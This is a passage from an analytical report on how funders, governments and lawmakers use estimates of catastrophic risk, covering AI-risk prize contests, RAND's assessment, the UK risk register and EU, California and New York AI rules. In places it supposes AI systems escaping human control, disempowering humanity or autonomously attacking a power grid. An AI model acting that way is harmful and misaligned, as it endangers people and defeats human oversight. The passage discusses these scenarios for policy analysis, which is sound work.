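So the 25% matters a great deal. Clancy prefers the superforecasters partly because the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower extinction risks. He also cites an earlier exercise in which biosecurity experts' middle estimates implied 2.75 biological attacks by the groups they considered between 2013 and 2022, but only one happened. This is weak evidence, because even if 2.75 had been exactly right, there would have been a 24% chance of one attack or none. Later results from the tournament count somewhat against his preference, because superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did, and Clancy expects AI to make bioweapons easier to develop.

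In March 2025, ten months after this version of the report, Open Philanthropy launched a fund of at least US$120 million for economic growth and scientific progress. The fund is consistent with Clancy's conclusion, but the organisation was already paying for work on innovation policy, so the timing does not establish that it relied directly on the report.

### Comparing one grant with another

Clancy's unit lets a funder compare very different grants. He assumes that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar for someone earning US$50,000 adds 1/50,000 of a unit. A year of healthy life counts as 2 units, the same as an extra dollar for each of 100,000 people at that income. A health programme that saves a healthy year for US$1,000 therefore scores 100, higher than the 68 for science.

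For catastrophes, funders often start with the size of the problem, how neglected it is and how tractable it is (how much progress extra money would buy). One way to combine them is:

deaths prevented = expected deaths × share of the problem solved by doubling the spending × proportional increase in spending

The table applies this to a US$10 million grant. The expected deaths from pandemics come from Clancy's two values of d and a population of 8 billion. The other inputs are invented, including a one-in-six chance per century of an eruption that kills 12 million people.

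| | Pandemics (superforecasters) | Pandemics (experts) | Large eruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 170,000 | 3.1 million | 20,000 |
| Current spending a year | US$1 billion | US$1 billion | US$20 million |
| Solved by doubling the spending | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Increase from the grant | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| Deaths prevented a year | 85 | 1,550 | 400 |

The volcano grant ranks higher on the superforecasters' risk estimates because so little money goes to volcanoes, while the pandemic grant ranks higher on the experts' estimates. Tractability, the share of a problem that doubling the spending would solve, matters as much as the risk estimate and usually has even less evidence behind it. If that share were 24% for pandemics instead of 5%, the pandemic grant would rank higher on the superforecasters' estimates too.

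The formula also treats each problem as separate, which is a serious fault when risks cascade. Emergency food production would help after an eruption, a nuclear war or a pandemic that kept farm workers at home. A funder who evaluates it only as preparation for eruptions will underestimate its benefit. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, the Stanford study, warns that work on a single risk can lead people to neglect others, and recommends measures that help with several at once.

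### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for arguments that would move its estimates of AI risk. Beckstead, who announced the contest, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AI at 15%, assuming that by 2070 developers had built AI able to replace human labour. The prize was US$500,000 for moving that figure down to 7% or up to 35%, and US$1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%.

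Beckstead wrote that better answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. Few funders have come so close to setting a public test of whether risk estimates directly change grants, although he did not specify which grants would change or at what estimate. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes would probably never be paid.

Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor to the Future Fund's contest, with US$225,000 in prizes. Its judges began with estimates of roughly 5% to 50% for a similar question. Alex Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, originally a Future Fund entry, was one of the winners and gave a best estimate of 1.6%.

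Bates took a chain of six steps from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy. In order, people have strong incentives to use advanced AI, safe systems are harder to build than unsafe ones, nobody deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic, it gets the opportunity to do great damage, it permanently disempowers humanity, and this amounts to an existential catastrophe. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the chance of each step, given the ones before. The average answers multiply to:

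97.2% × 72.8% × 62.5% × 85.1% × 57.0% × 87.2% = 18.7%

To show the uncertainty, Bates picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, because one very low answer makes the whole product small, however high the others are. About 5% were above 50%.

The 1.6% is a geometric mean of these results, which gives much more weight to low values than an ordinary average does. The ordinary average is still close to 18.7%. If a funder thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 40%, the ordinary average is 20%, while Bates's method gives 2.5%. The 20% is the right figure for placing a bet or calculating an expected loss. Beckstead had defined his 15% as fair betting odds, so the 1.6% was a poor reason to lower it.

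Bates's method treats errors in one step as unrelated to errors in the next, whereas SaferAI's simulation takes all the factors in a run from the same expert. Someone who underestimates how hard it is to build safe AI may well also underestimate how hard it is to stop an unsafe one. Accounting for this link would raise the average.

The spread of results is more useful than the headline figure. If the risk is probably either very low or very high, finding out which is very valuable, and Bates recommends that funders pay for research that could do so. One question the essay singles out is whether it will be easy to give AI safe goals.

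The Future Fund closed before any entry could affect its grants. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winners from 135 entries and reported no new estimate or change in grants. The judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays. Open Philanthropy also gave US$75,000 to the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, calling the tournament's results the best recent challenge to its own view of AI. It had recommended US$6.3 million for the organisers' future research in December 2022, before they published those results. The contest may have changed how staff thought about AI risk, but there is no public evidence that it changed Open Philanthropy's grants.

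### How Congress came to pay for an asteroid survey

Asteroid research is a much clearer case of direct use. In 1994 the astronomers Clark Chapman and David Morrison estimated a 1-in-10,000 chance that an object about 2 km across would hit the Earth in the next century and kill a large part of humanity. If the impact killed a quarter of the world's 1994 population, the expected toll would average 1,400 deaths a year over the century. That July, fragments of a comet struck Jupiter, and a committee of the US House of Representatives asked NASA to plan a search. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km.

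In 2003 a NASA team compared the costs and benefits of looking for smaller objects. It recommended finding 90% of potentially hazardous objects wider than 140 metres, at a cost of US$236 million to US$397 million. Congress wrote the same percentage and size into law in 2005, with a deadline of 2020.

The risk estimates determined the target, but the money needed to reach it came much more slowly. NASA spent about US$4 million on the work in 2009 and US$40 million in 2014, when its inspector general reported that astronomers had found only about a tenth of the objects. The budget reached about US$150 million in 2019, much of it for a deflection test. NASA missed the deadline, and by 2025 astronomers had found somewhat less than half of the objects.

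A survey lowers the estimated risk by showing that particular asteroids will miss Earth. By 2010, when most of the largest asteroids were known, the US National Research Council estimated that impacts would kill an average of 91 people a year. At US$10 million per death, the expected loss was US$910 million a year worldwide, of which the American share was about US$36 million. NASA's spending on asteroid hazards in 2014 was close to the American share.

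### Public money for tipping points

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £81 million over five years on a programme called Forecasting Tipping Points. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change keeps itself going. The researchers aim to build early warning systems for the Greenland ice sheet and for the subpolar gyre, a system of currents south of Greenland. The two could form a cascade, because meltwater from Greenland makes the surrounding seawater less salty and therefore less likely to sink. This could weaken the gyre and cool north-western Europe.

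Evidence on the likelihood of abrupt cooling in the North Atlantic subpolar gyre is still limited. *On the risk of abrupt changes in the North Atlantic subpolar gyre in CMIP6 models* (Swingedouw et al., 2021) reports abrupt cooling in 4 of 35 climate models, or 11%. Among the 11 models that best represented the layering of the water, the share was 36%. Neither figure is a true probability, because the models share many assumptions and could all be wrong in the same way.

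Astronomers can check an asteroid's orbit the next clear night. In February 2025 NASA put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at 3.1%, and new observations reduced it to almost nothing within about a week. Nobody can test a forecast of the gyre's collapse so quickly. The least certain part of an asteroid estimate is the cascade that would follow an impact, from dust in the air to failed harvests and famine.

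ARIA's programme exists to improve the evidence, so its weaker evidence does not make it a worse use of money. The programme's value depends on what people could do with a warning. NASA changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it, so people who were warned of an impact could prevent it. Nobody has shown how to stop the gyre from collapsing, so a warning would mainly give farmers and energy planners time to adapt.

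### When donors pay for the research that informs them

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that a few wealthy donors support the study of existential risk and that the field's most influential approach reflects a narrow set of values. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy alone had given US$196 million for work on AI risks, US$99 million for biosecurity and US$37 million for other projects on global catastrophic risks, although not all the AI grants concerned existential risk. A later version of the paper (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) adds that donors often hold advisory positions in the field.

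Cremer and Kemp call the dominant approach to studying existential risk "techno-utopian". It combines the hope that humans will become something better, the aim of maximising total wellbeing, and the belief that people should often decide what to do now based on the far future. Under its original definition of existential risk, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree. They also criticise the field for concentrating on separate threats and expected values while neglecting what disaster researchers know about vulnerability. They want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction, and to give the public more say in which risks are worth taking.

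The Stanford study of cascading risks, which Open Philanthropy funded, shows how closely donors and researchers can be connected. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* (2021) records a separate US$1.5 million for student education at the initiative that hosted the study, and Open Philanthropy's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative general support* records another US$630,000. Founders Pledge also recommended the initiative to its donors in *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, mentioning that its research partner, Open Philanthropy, did too. None of this shows that the money influenced the findings. The study disclosed its grant, and its warning against concentrating on single risks is awkward for Open Philanthropy, which has separate programmes for AI and biosecurity.

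Estimates from different places may also depend on the same source. Beckstead based his 15% partly on Carlsmith's report, and Bates took the six steps from it. Clancy used the beliefs of Open Philanthropy's contest judges to help set the yearly chance that the world changes beyond recognition. If a funder found that these estimates roughly agreed, the agreement would provide less independent support than it seemed to.

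Defenders of the field reply that scholars only offer ideas, not decisions. Cremer and Kemp answer that the scholars are deliberately gaining influence, and that a British prime minister and the UN secretary-general have both taken up their ideas. A better reply is that the case for spending more to guard against catastrophes does not need techno-utopian values. Jones, and Shulman and Thornley, made that case by counting only people alive today. But this does not settle Clancy's question, because the answer under either forecast depends on how much the future is worth.

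Some funders also pay for criticism of their views. Five of the six winning essays in Open Philanthropy's contest challenged a reason for thinking that the danger from AI was large or near. Cremer and Kemp were able to publish while working at institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that relied on some of these donors, but they wrote at the time that colleagues had urged them not to publish, largely for fear of offending funders. In the contests, funders asked mainly for better estimates of AI risk, and Beckstead said he liked entries with explicit probabilities. Such contests are a good way to find errors in an estimate, but they give little encouragement to people who think the funder is asking the wrong question.

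A small field may have few donors because governments have paid for little of the work. Asteroid research also depends heavily on one funder, NASA, but astronomers in Europe calculate the same orbits independently and would notice a mistake. Relying on a few donors is more worrying in research on AI or engineered pandemics, because nobody can check the forecasts in the same way.

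## How governments assess catastrophic risks

Governments can commission their own assessments instead of relying on donor-funded estimates. The US Congress ordered one in 2022, and the UK publishes a regularly updated register of national risks.

### The US Act of 2022

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became U.S. law on 23 December 2022 as part of the yearly defence authorisation act. It makes the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responsible for assessing global catastrophic and existential risk. They must coordinate with officials from across the government, including NASA, the Treasury and the armed forces.

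The Act defines global catastrophic risk broadly, with no threshold in deaths or dollars. It defines existential risk only as the risk of human extinction, so a permanent worldwide dictatorship would not count.

Homeland Security had a year to send Congress its first report and must send another every ten years. Each report must include expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. For individual threats, the Act requires such estimates only where they are "reasonably feasible and credible". The report must also forecast whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years.

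The second half of the Act requires Homeland Security to add an annex to each of the government's interagency disaster plans, explaining how to provide food, water, shelter and other necessities after a "catastrophic incident". The planners must assume that several layers of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the armed forces are fighting a war or otherwise unable to help much.

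These assumptions describe the outcome of a cascade, so FEMA can plan for it without knowing its cause or likelihood. But they also make the plans largely independent of the assessment. Congress wrote the assumptions before anyone had done the assessment, and the Act does not specify how the findings should change the plans. A catastrophic incident also need not be global, since a hurricane that overwhelmed one state could qualify.

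The Act is also weak on enforcement. Under the U.S. Code, FEMA must test the strategy in a national exercise within a year of adding the annex, and Homeland Security must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. But the annexes have no deadline, so the later deadlines might never take effect. The Secretary's only new power is to coordinate the assessments and reports.

The original bill in the U.S. Congress would have given the assessment more authority than the final law did. A committee co-chaired by a representative of the President would have been created, and the President would have submitted the assessment. The committee would have included the chair of the Federal Reserve, who is not among the officials listed in the final law, even though banking is one of the best-studied sources of cascades. According to *Senate Report 117-254*, the committee would also have reported on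 whether the government's plans to keep operating were adequate for each risk.

### RAND's assessment of six hazards

Homeland Security and FEMA asked a research centre run by RAND to do the assessment. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed unclassified research on the six hazards below. It narrowed the Act's general term "emerging technologies" to AI and synthetic biology. RAND's newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), presented the report as new on 31 October 2024, ten months after Homeland Security's deadline for reporting to Congress.

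| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | A supereruption about once in 15,000 years | Clear that they happen; timing, place and global effects uncertain |
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | About once in 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less predictable |
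| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Good near-term temperature forecasts; tipping points uncertain |
| Pandemic | No overall figure | Strong for more natural pandemics; little on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Few data and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues considered four kinds of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of "human capability", which includes people's health and control over their surroundings. They sorted deaths into broad bands, from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more", and the other three by intensity, geographical extent and duration. They did not want to rely on deaths alone because a disaster that killed relatively few people could still stop society from functioning.

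Even the volcanic figure, one of the better supported, depends on a large correction. Geologists have identified 47 supereruptions, most of them from the past 50 million years. A simple count would give roughly one every million years, but erosion and burial have destroyed many of the deposits. The figure also depends on the size of eruption counted. Eruptions one step down the scale, about a tenth as large, happen once or twice every 1,000 years, which is 15 to 30 times as often as supereruptions, and each would disrupt at least a whole region.

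### Why RAND did not focus on probabilities

In a section headed "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities", Willis and colleagues give two objections to probabilities and argue for an alternative.

Willis and colleagues first object that the evidence is too thin, for reasons that vary by hazard. AI is entirely new, the precedents for supervolcanoes are rare and very old, and scientists poorly understand the processes behind extreme climate change. Structured surveys of experts can sometimes fill such gaps, but Willis and colleagues think they would probably fall short for very new or poorly understood risks. For the foreseeable future, they would have low confidence in any estimate of such a risk's probability, whatever its source.

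Willis and colleagues also object to using probabilities to compare the six hazards, as analysts often do when they rank risks by expected loss. They argue that ranking these hazards mainly by probability would hide more than it revealed, because some are rare natural events, some are long-standing human activities whose dangers are changing, and AI is a new activity that has not yet caused a catastrophe.

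Some governments assess catastrophic risks by describing how each hazard could unfold, which some researchers call a "storyline". These researchers argue that people respond more readily to events than to probabilities. A storyline also separates the well-understood parts of a causal chain from the poorly understood ones, and it suggests places to intervene. Officials can test a plan against the storyline, revise the plan and test it again. Asking the same questions about every hazard allows some comparison between them.

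The nuclear estimates support the first objection. The highest is an 80% chance of nuclear war over a century, which would mean about a 38% chance in the next 30 years if the risk were the same every year. The lowest estimate is close to zero. A cumulative 30-year figure for all six hazards would therefore depend heavily on which nuclear estimate the analyst chose.

The second objection is weaker for natural hazards. Over 30 years, the chance of a supereruption is about 0.2%, and the chance of an impact by a 3 km object is about 0.0003%. The eruption is nearly 700 times as likely, which would matter to a government dividing money between volcano monitoring and asteroid searches.

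Storylines have the same limit that Touzet and colleagues found in scenarios without estimates. RAND gives the example of a solar storm that damages the electricity grid. An official can see from the storyline why spare high-voltage transformers would help, since new ones take a long time to make. But to decide whether to buy 10 or 1,000, the official also needs some idea of how likely the storm is.

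RAND's choice was reasonable for AI and engineered pandemics, but it left part of Congress's request unanswered. The Act attaches no "where feasible" condition to the cumulative estimate, yet Willis and colleagues leave it out of their list of tasks they undertook. A range from almost nothing to more than a third would have done little to help set a budget, but it would have shown Congress how much the total depends on the nuclear estimates.

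RAND sorts the hazards by the quality of the evidence and how far the damage would spread, rather than by probability. It recommends making plans where the evidence is adequate, funding research to reduce uncertainty, and adapting plans to uncertainty that research cannot remove. For AI, its table of possible measures lists response and recovery as "not applicable" because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. That seems too pessimistic, because FEMA could prepare to supply food and water during a long infrastructure failure whether or not AI caused it. The Act's planning assumptions call for this.

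### Cascades outside the main analysis

Willis and colleagues name four factors that determine how the risks are changing: technology, global governance, failures of human development, and interactions among the hazards. They assess only the direct effects of each hazard, but acknowledge that indirect effects also deserve consideration.

They do not apply this limit strictly. They warn in their summary that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly. They also list amplifying nuclear war, pandemics and climate change among AI's most significant consequences. But the summary gives no likelihood for any combination of hazards. As the nuclear example shows, a focus on direct effects can miss most of the deaths.

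The limit reflects how little is known. Willis and colleagues have medium confidence in current knowledge of recovery from catastrophes, because there are some historical examples, but low confidence in current knowledge of how a hazard leads to the collapse of civilisation or to extinction. They warn that low confidence does not mean low probability, so leaving these steps out of the main analysis is not evidence that they are unlikely.

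A storyline suits a cascade because an analyst can trace the chain of events and mark its weak links without assigning a probability to any of them. RAND could have followed one chain across several hazards, such as an AI-designed pandemic leading to a war.

The narrow scope also affects how people can use the results. AEI's *Global Existential Risks*, a commentary on the RAND report, stresses that the report does not identify climate change as an existential risk and describes the corresponding risks as local and regional. That does not settle the concern Kemp and colleagues raised in *Climate Endgame*, which was largely that regional failures could spread through connected systems.

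### The British register

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment. That assessment is classified, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. However, most of the method is public, and the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials score each risk.

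They begin with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, they assume up to half the population falls ill. Experts from industry, charities and universities then challenge the assessments. Excluding extremes removes many of the outcomes the US Act covers, though it makes sense for a hospital planning its staffing.

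Each scenario gets a score from 1 to 5 for impact and another for likelihood. The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. The likelihood score covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards. The last column below converts it to the US Act's horizon, assuming the risk stays constant.

| Likelihood score | Chance in 5 years | Equivalent chance in 30 years |
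|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 1.2–6% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 6–26% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 26–82% |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 82% |

A pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. One occurring within 30 years could therefore be anywhere from unlikely to very likely. This estimate justifies preparing for a pandemic but is too imprecise to calculate how much to spend.

The grid works poorly for the rarest catastrophes. Any natural hazard that happens less often than about once every 2,500 years gets the lowest likelihood score, so a supereruption and a 3 km asteroid impact would score the same on likelihood. Impact scores stop at 5, which a long national power cut already gets, so human extinction could not score any higher.

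For malicious risks such as cyberattacks, officials look only two years ahead because these threats change faster, so two risks with the same likelihood score can have different yearly probabilities. A 10% chance over two years is about 5% a year, while a 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year.

The register also scores risks mainly by harm within the UK, even if the event happens abroad, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition. The score for a nuclear war between India and Pakistan that killed 57 million people, as in Gajewski and colleagues' simulation, would therefore depend mostly on effects in the UK such as lost trade and higher food prices.

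### Linked and slow-moving risks in the UK

The register's 2026 edition contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios. Some of the separate risks also include cascades. For example, a national power cut would quickly disrupt water, sewage, fuel and communications. The register therefore comes closer than RAND's assessment to counting the full damage from a single trigger.

But a grid with one position for each risk cannot show how much one risk raises the probability of another. If a cyberattack made a national power cut ten times as likely, the two dots would look the same as if the risks were unrelated. *Common cascade risk models and how to use them* makes the broader criticism that the UK's national risk assessments do not consider the consequences of the risks they list. That goes too far for the 2026 register, in which officials score consequences and describe some knock-on effects.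 The criticism is fairer if it means that officials do not trace the links from one risk to the next.

Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* also criticised an earlier edition of the register for using the word "cascading" only twice and leaving out slow-moving risks. The UK Government has since covered slow-moving risks in a separate document, *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which identifies 26, including climate change, resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, and the evolving effects of AI.

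Separating chronic risks from sudden ones is sensible, because the chance that something will happen at least once in five years means little for a process already under way. But the separation could hide cascades in which a slow change makes a sudden disaster worse. To prevent this, the officials responsible for each sudden risk must now provide evidence of how the chronic risks interact with it.

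Other public bodies have adopted the method. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2025) uses techniques from the national assessment to examine health threats over five years. One of its seven themes is "combined events".

### What the assessments changed

The effect of disasters on the UK's risk register is easier to show than the register's effect on spending. Officials added a "digital resilience failure" after the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and used lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal to revise the power-cut scenario. Analysis, rather than a disaster, led them to raise the impact score for a water supply failure to 5, because they found that it would disrupt essential services much more than they had expected. This conceptual use of analysis could lead hospitals and water companies to prepare differently.

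The government also keeps stockpiles and response teams to deal with consequences that many risks share. The UK Government's (2026) progress report on its Resilience Action Plan lists a new Supply Chains Centre, a transport resilience strategy and a coming review of the Civil Contingencies Act, the main law on emergency planning. All three match concerns in the register, but this does not show that a risk score led to any of them.

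Governments can rate a risk highly and still prepare badly for it. Pandemic influenza was among the most serious risks in British registers for more than a decade before Covid-19. The public inquiry into the UK's response concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

In the United States, it is unclear whether FEMA has finished the annexes or whether RAND's assessment has changed any budget or rule. In the first week of his second term, President Trump called for dissolving FEMA "in its current form", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). Brown's *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency was rebuilding after a year of upheaval.

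Later that month, FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, redefined emergency management as the "strategic coordination of emergency services". *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission* (Gardner, 2026) describes this as a possible break with the agency's earlier role. The Act still requires FEMA to help plan for disasters in which many of those services have stopped working.

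Homeland Security has continued to pay for research on catastrophes. In November 2026, a RAND team including Roberts (2026) published *What Makes Catastrophic Incidents Different?*, which lists eight factors and a set of questions to help emergency managers recognise early that a disaster could become a catastrophe. These could help FEMA respond to a cascade already under way, but they do not update the 2024 assessment.

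The next assessment under the Act is due in December 2033. Paul Christiano has warned of a high risk of an AI takeover in a period that ends four years before then. Even if he is wrong, a ten-year cycle suits supervolcanoes much better than AI. Homeland Security could update the AI chapter sooner, since the Act only sets a deadline for each report.

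## How legislators and regulators write catastrophic risk into rules

Only legislators and regulators can turn an assessment such as RAND's into legal duties. The European Union, California and New York have all written duties for developers of the most powerful AI models. All three use computing power to decide which models to cover, and California and New York also define a catastrophe by the number of casualties or the amount of money lost. None sets a maximum allowed probability of a catastrophe.

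### How officials receive the research

*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) reports on 16 interviews from late 2019 and 2020 with people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants in the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies or civil society groups. Nathan and Hyams found them through their own contacts and those of earlier interviewees. They asked open questions about the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years and sorted the answers into four themes: scepticism, realism, influence and "governance outside of government".

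Most interviewees thought existing arrangements were inadequate, and several expected governments to act only after a disaster. In late 2019, months before Covid-19 spread around the world, one senior adviser feared that governments would take pandemics seriously only once something had happened, as the United States had done with homeland security after September 2001.

Interviewees described what makes officials think short-term. An epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because others see emergencies as unpredictable and exceptional. An international civil servant said that colleagues respond to their member states' instructions, the 24-hour news cycle and agencies competing for the same budget. Another interviewee put more weight on scarce attention, comparing lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs".

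These two explanations call for different remedies. A clear briefing or a standing duty to review the subject could be enough if officials neglect a risk because they are busy, but better research will not help much if elections or competition between states reward that neglect. Nathan and Hyams found evidence of both problems and considered the second much harder to solve.

The interviewees' comments on influence were largely about language. One said that when a health ministry asks a finance ministry for money for "preparedness", the finance ministry asks what that means and what return it will get, and there is no standard definition. Another thought that the phrase "global catastrophic risk" scared senior leaders and that "tail end risk mitigation" would fit better with terms they already used. A cost-benefit analysis does estimate the return, which was five dollars for every dollar spent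 in the earlier example of hazards A and B, but a finance ministry would then ask where the 20% chance of B after A had come from.

One interviewee said that an argument about catastrophic risk had persuaded a senior congressional aide, and that he had helped the aide change a few words in a directive. As a result, he said, a significant amount of money went to ethics research, though the member of Congress neither cared about the issue nor understood it. This would be direct use, but the only evidence is his account of his own success, and he did not mention a probability.

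Interviewees were most hopeful about measures outside government, such as codes of conduct, conditions on research grants, and pressure from investors and insurers. They did not spontaneously suggest reforms to their own institutions, such as a commissioner for future generations.

The sample was only sixteen people chosen through contacts, so it cannot show how common any of these views are, and Nathan and Hyams do not claim that it can. Not all of the interviewees worked directly on catastrophic risk. The interviews also predate ChatGPT and all the AI laws discussed below, so officials may now find the subject less strange.

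In a companion study, *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed 15 AI and biotechnology researchers, four-fifths of them in the United States. Many had what they call an "engineering mindset", a strong preference for understanding and building things over thinking about rules. One senior AI researcher found policy "boring and distressing". A computer scientist said that colleagues knew someone would have to build institutions to control advanced AI but assumed it was "somebody else's job".

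The same researchers often had detailed ideas about regulation, especially in fields close to their own. One had seen the rules for DNA synthesis develop and was amazed that protein design had nothing similar. Lawmakers who want advice while a technology is still easy to change therefore have to get it from people who would mostly rather be doing laboratory work.

### Three sets of rules for AI

The table compares the rules as they stood in late 2026. The EU column combines the binding AI Act with its voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the Act. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model.

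| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Duties apply since August 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| What triggers duties | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the European Commission | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue above US$500 million | As in California |
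| Size of harm | No number | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than US$1 billion in property damage | Follows California's definition |
| Probability | Companies estimate it, in words or numbers; no limit | "Foreseeable and material"; no number | "Foreseeable and material"; no number |
| Risk model required | Yes, for companies that sign the Code | No | No |
| Who checks | Outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the EU's AI Office | Mainly the company; the Attorney General can sue | Mainly the company; a new state office can make rules |
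| Harm through a chain of events | Counts explicitly | Counts if the model "materially" contributes and the harm comes from a single incident | Follows California's definition |

In the AI Act, "systemic risk" means a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale from a model to the products built on it. The definition does not require a whole system to fail.

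The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The analysis has five parts, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*: gathering background information, testing the model, modelling the risk, estimating it, and monitoring the model after release. The estimate has to cover probability and severity, but a company may express it as a word such as "moderate" instead of a number.

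The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing it with tiers it has set itself. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that published Lohn's brief, points out that companies choose how much risk to accept but have to fix their criteria in advance, so they cannot relax the criteria just before a release. The tiers have to be measurable and based on the model's capabilities. A company can therefore comply with the Code without setting a maximum probability.

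Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still assess and reduce systemic risks under the AI Act, but they can show in another way that they have done so. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply and how they use outside assessors. The law does not specify how strict the thresholds should be, so a company with a weak framework can comply more easily than one with a strict framework.

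California can fine a company up to US$1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the full rules cover. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or US$300 million for a company with a turnover of US$10 billion.

California also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Officials could therefore learn about a dangerous unreleased model before the public does. The summaries are exempt from public records law, so outside researchers could not check the developers' reasoning.

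New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed the replacement, which closely follows California's law. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), checked on 10 November, still gives the law's starting date as 1 January 2027.

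New York's version is stricter in some ways. Companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, can write detailed rules. A bill introduced in May 2026 would have that office set minimum standards to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", but it is still in committee, according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026).

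All three sets of rules use computing power because a company can calculate it before training a model, when nobody can test what the model will do. But developers can train more capable models with the same computing power every year. If better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁵, far below the American threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

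### When harm through a chain of events counts

The EU's Code deals with cascades most directly, listing compounding or cascading effects among the characteristics that help companies recognise a systemic risk. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also covers harm that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly".

Suppose an AI system acting without human supervision attacks a power grid. Hospital generators fail during the blackout, and 60 patients die over the following week. These deaths should count under California's catastrophic risk rules because the system contributed materially to them, even if indirectly, and they arose from one attack.

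If the system stole US$1 million from each of 2,000 companies over a year, the losses would total US$2 billion, twice the threshold. But none of the thefts would count as a catastrophe unless a court treated the whole campaign as a single incident. The single-incident rule suits explosions and epidemics better than damage that builds up slowly.

The law also excludes losses in the value of shares. This is sensible when a new AI product lowers competitors' share prices without harming anyone else, but the exclusion also covers losses from a panic. If an attack on one bank started a panic that cut US$500 billion from the value of the stock market, that loss would not count, although falling asset prices are one of the main ways in which financial crises spread.

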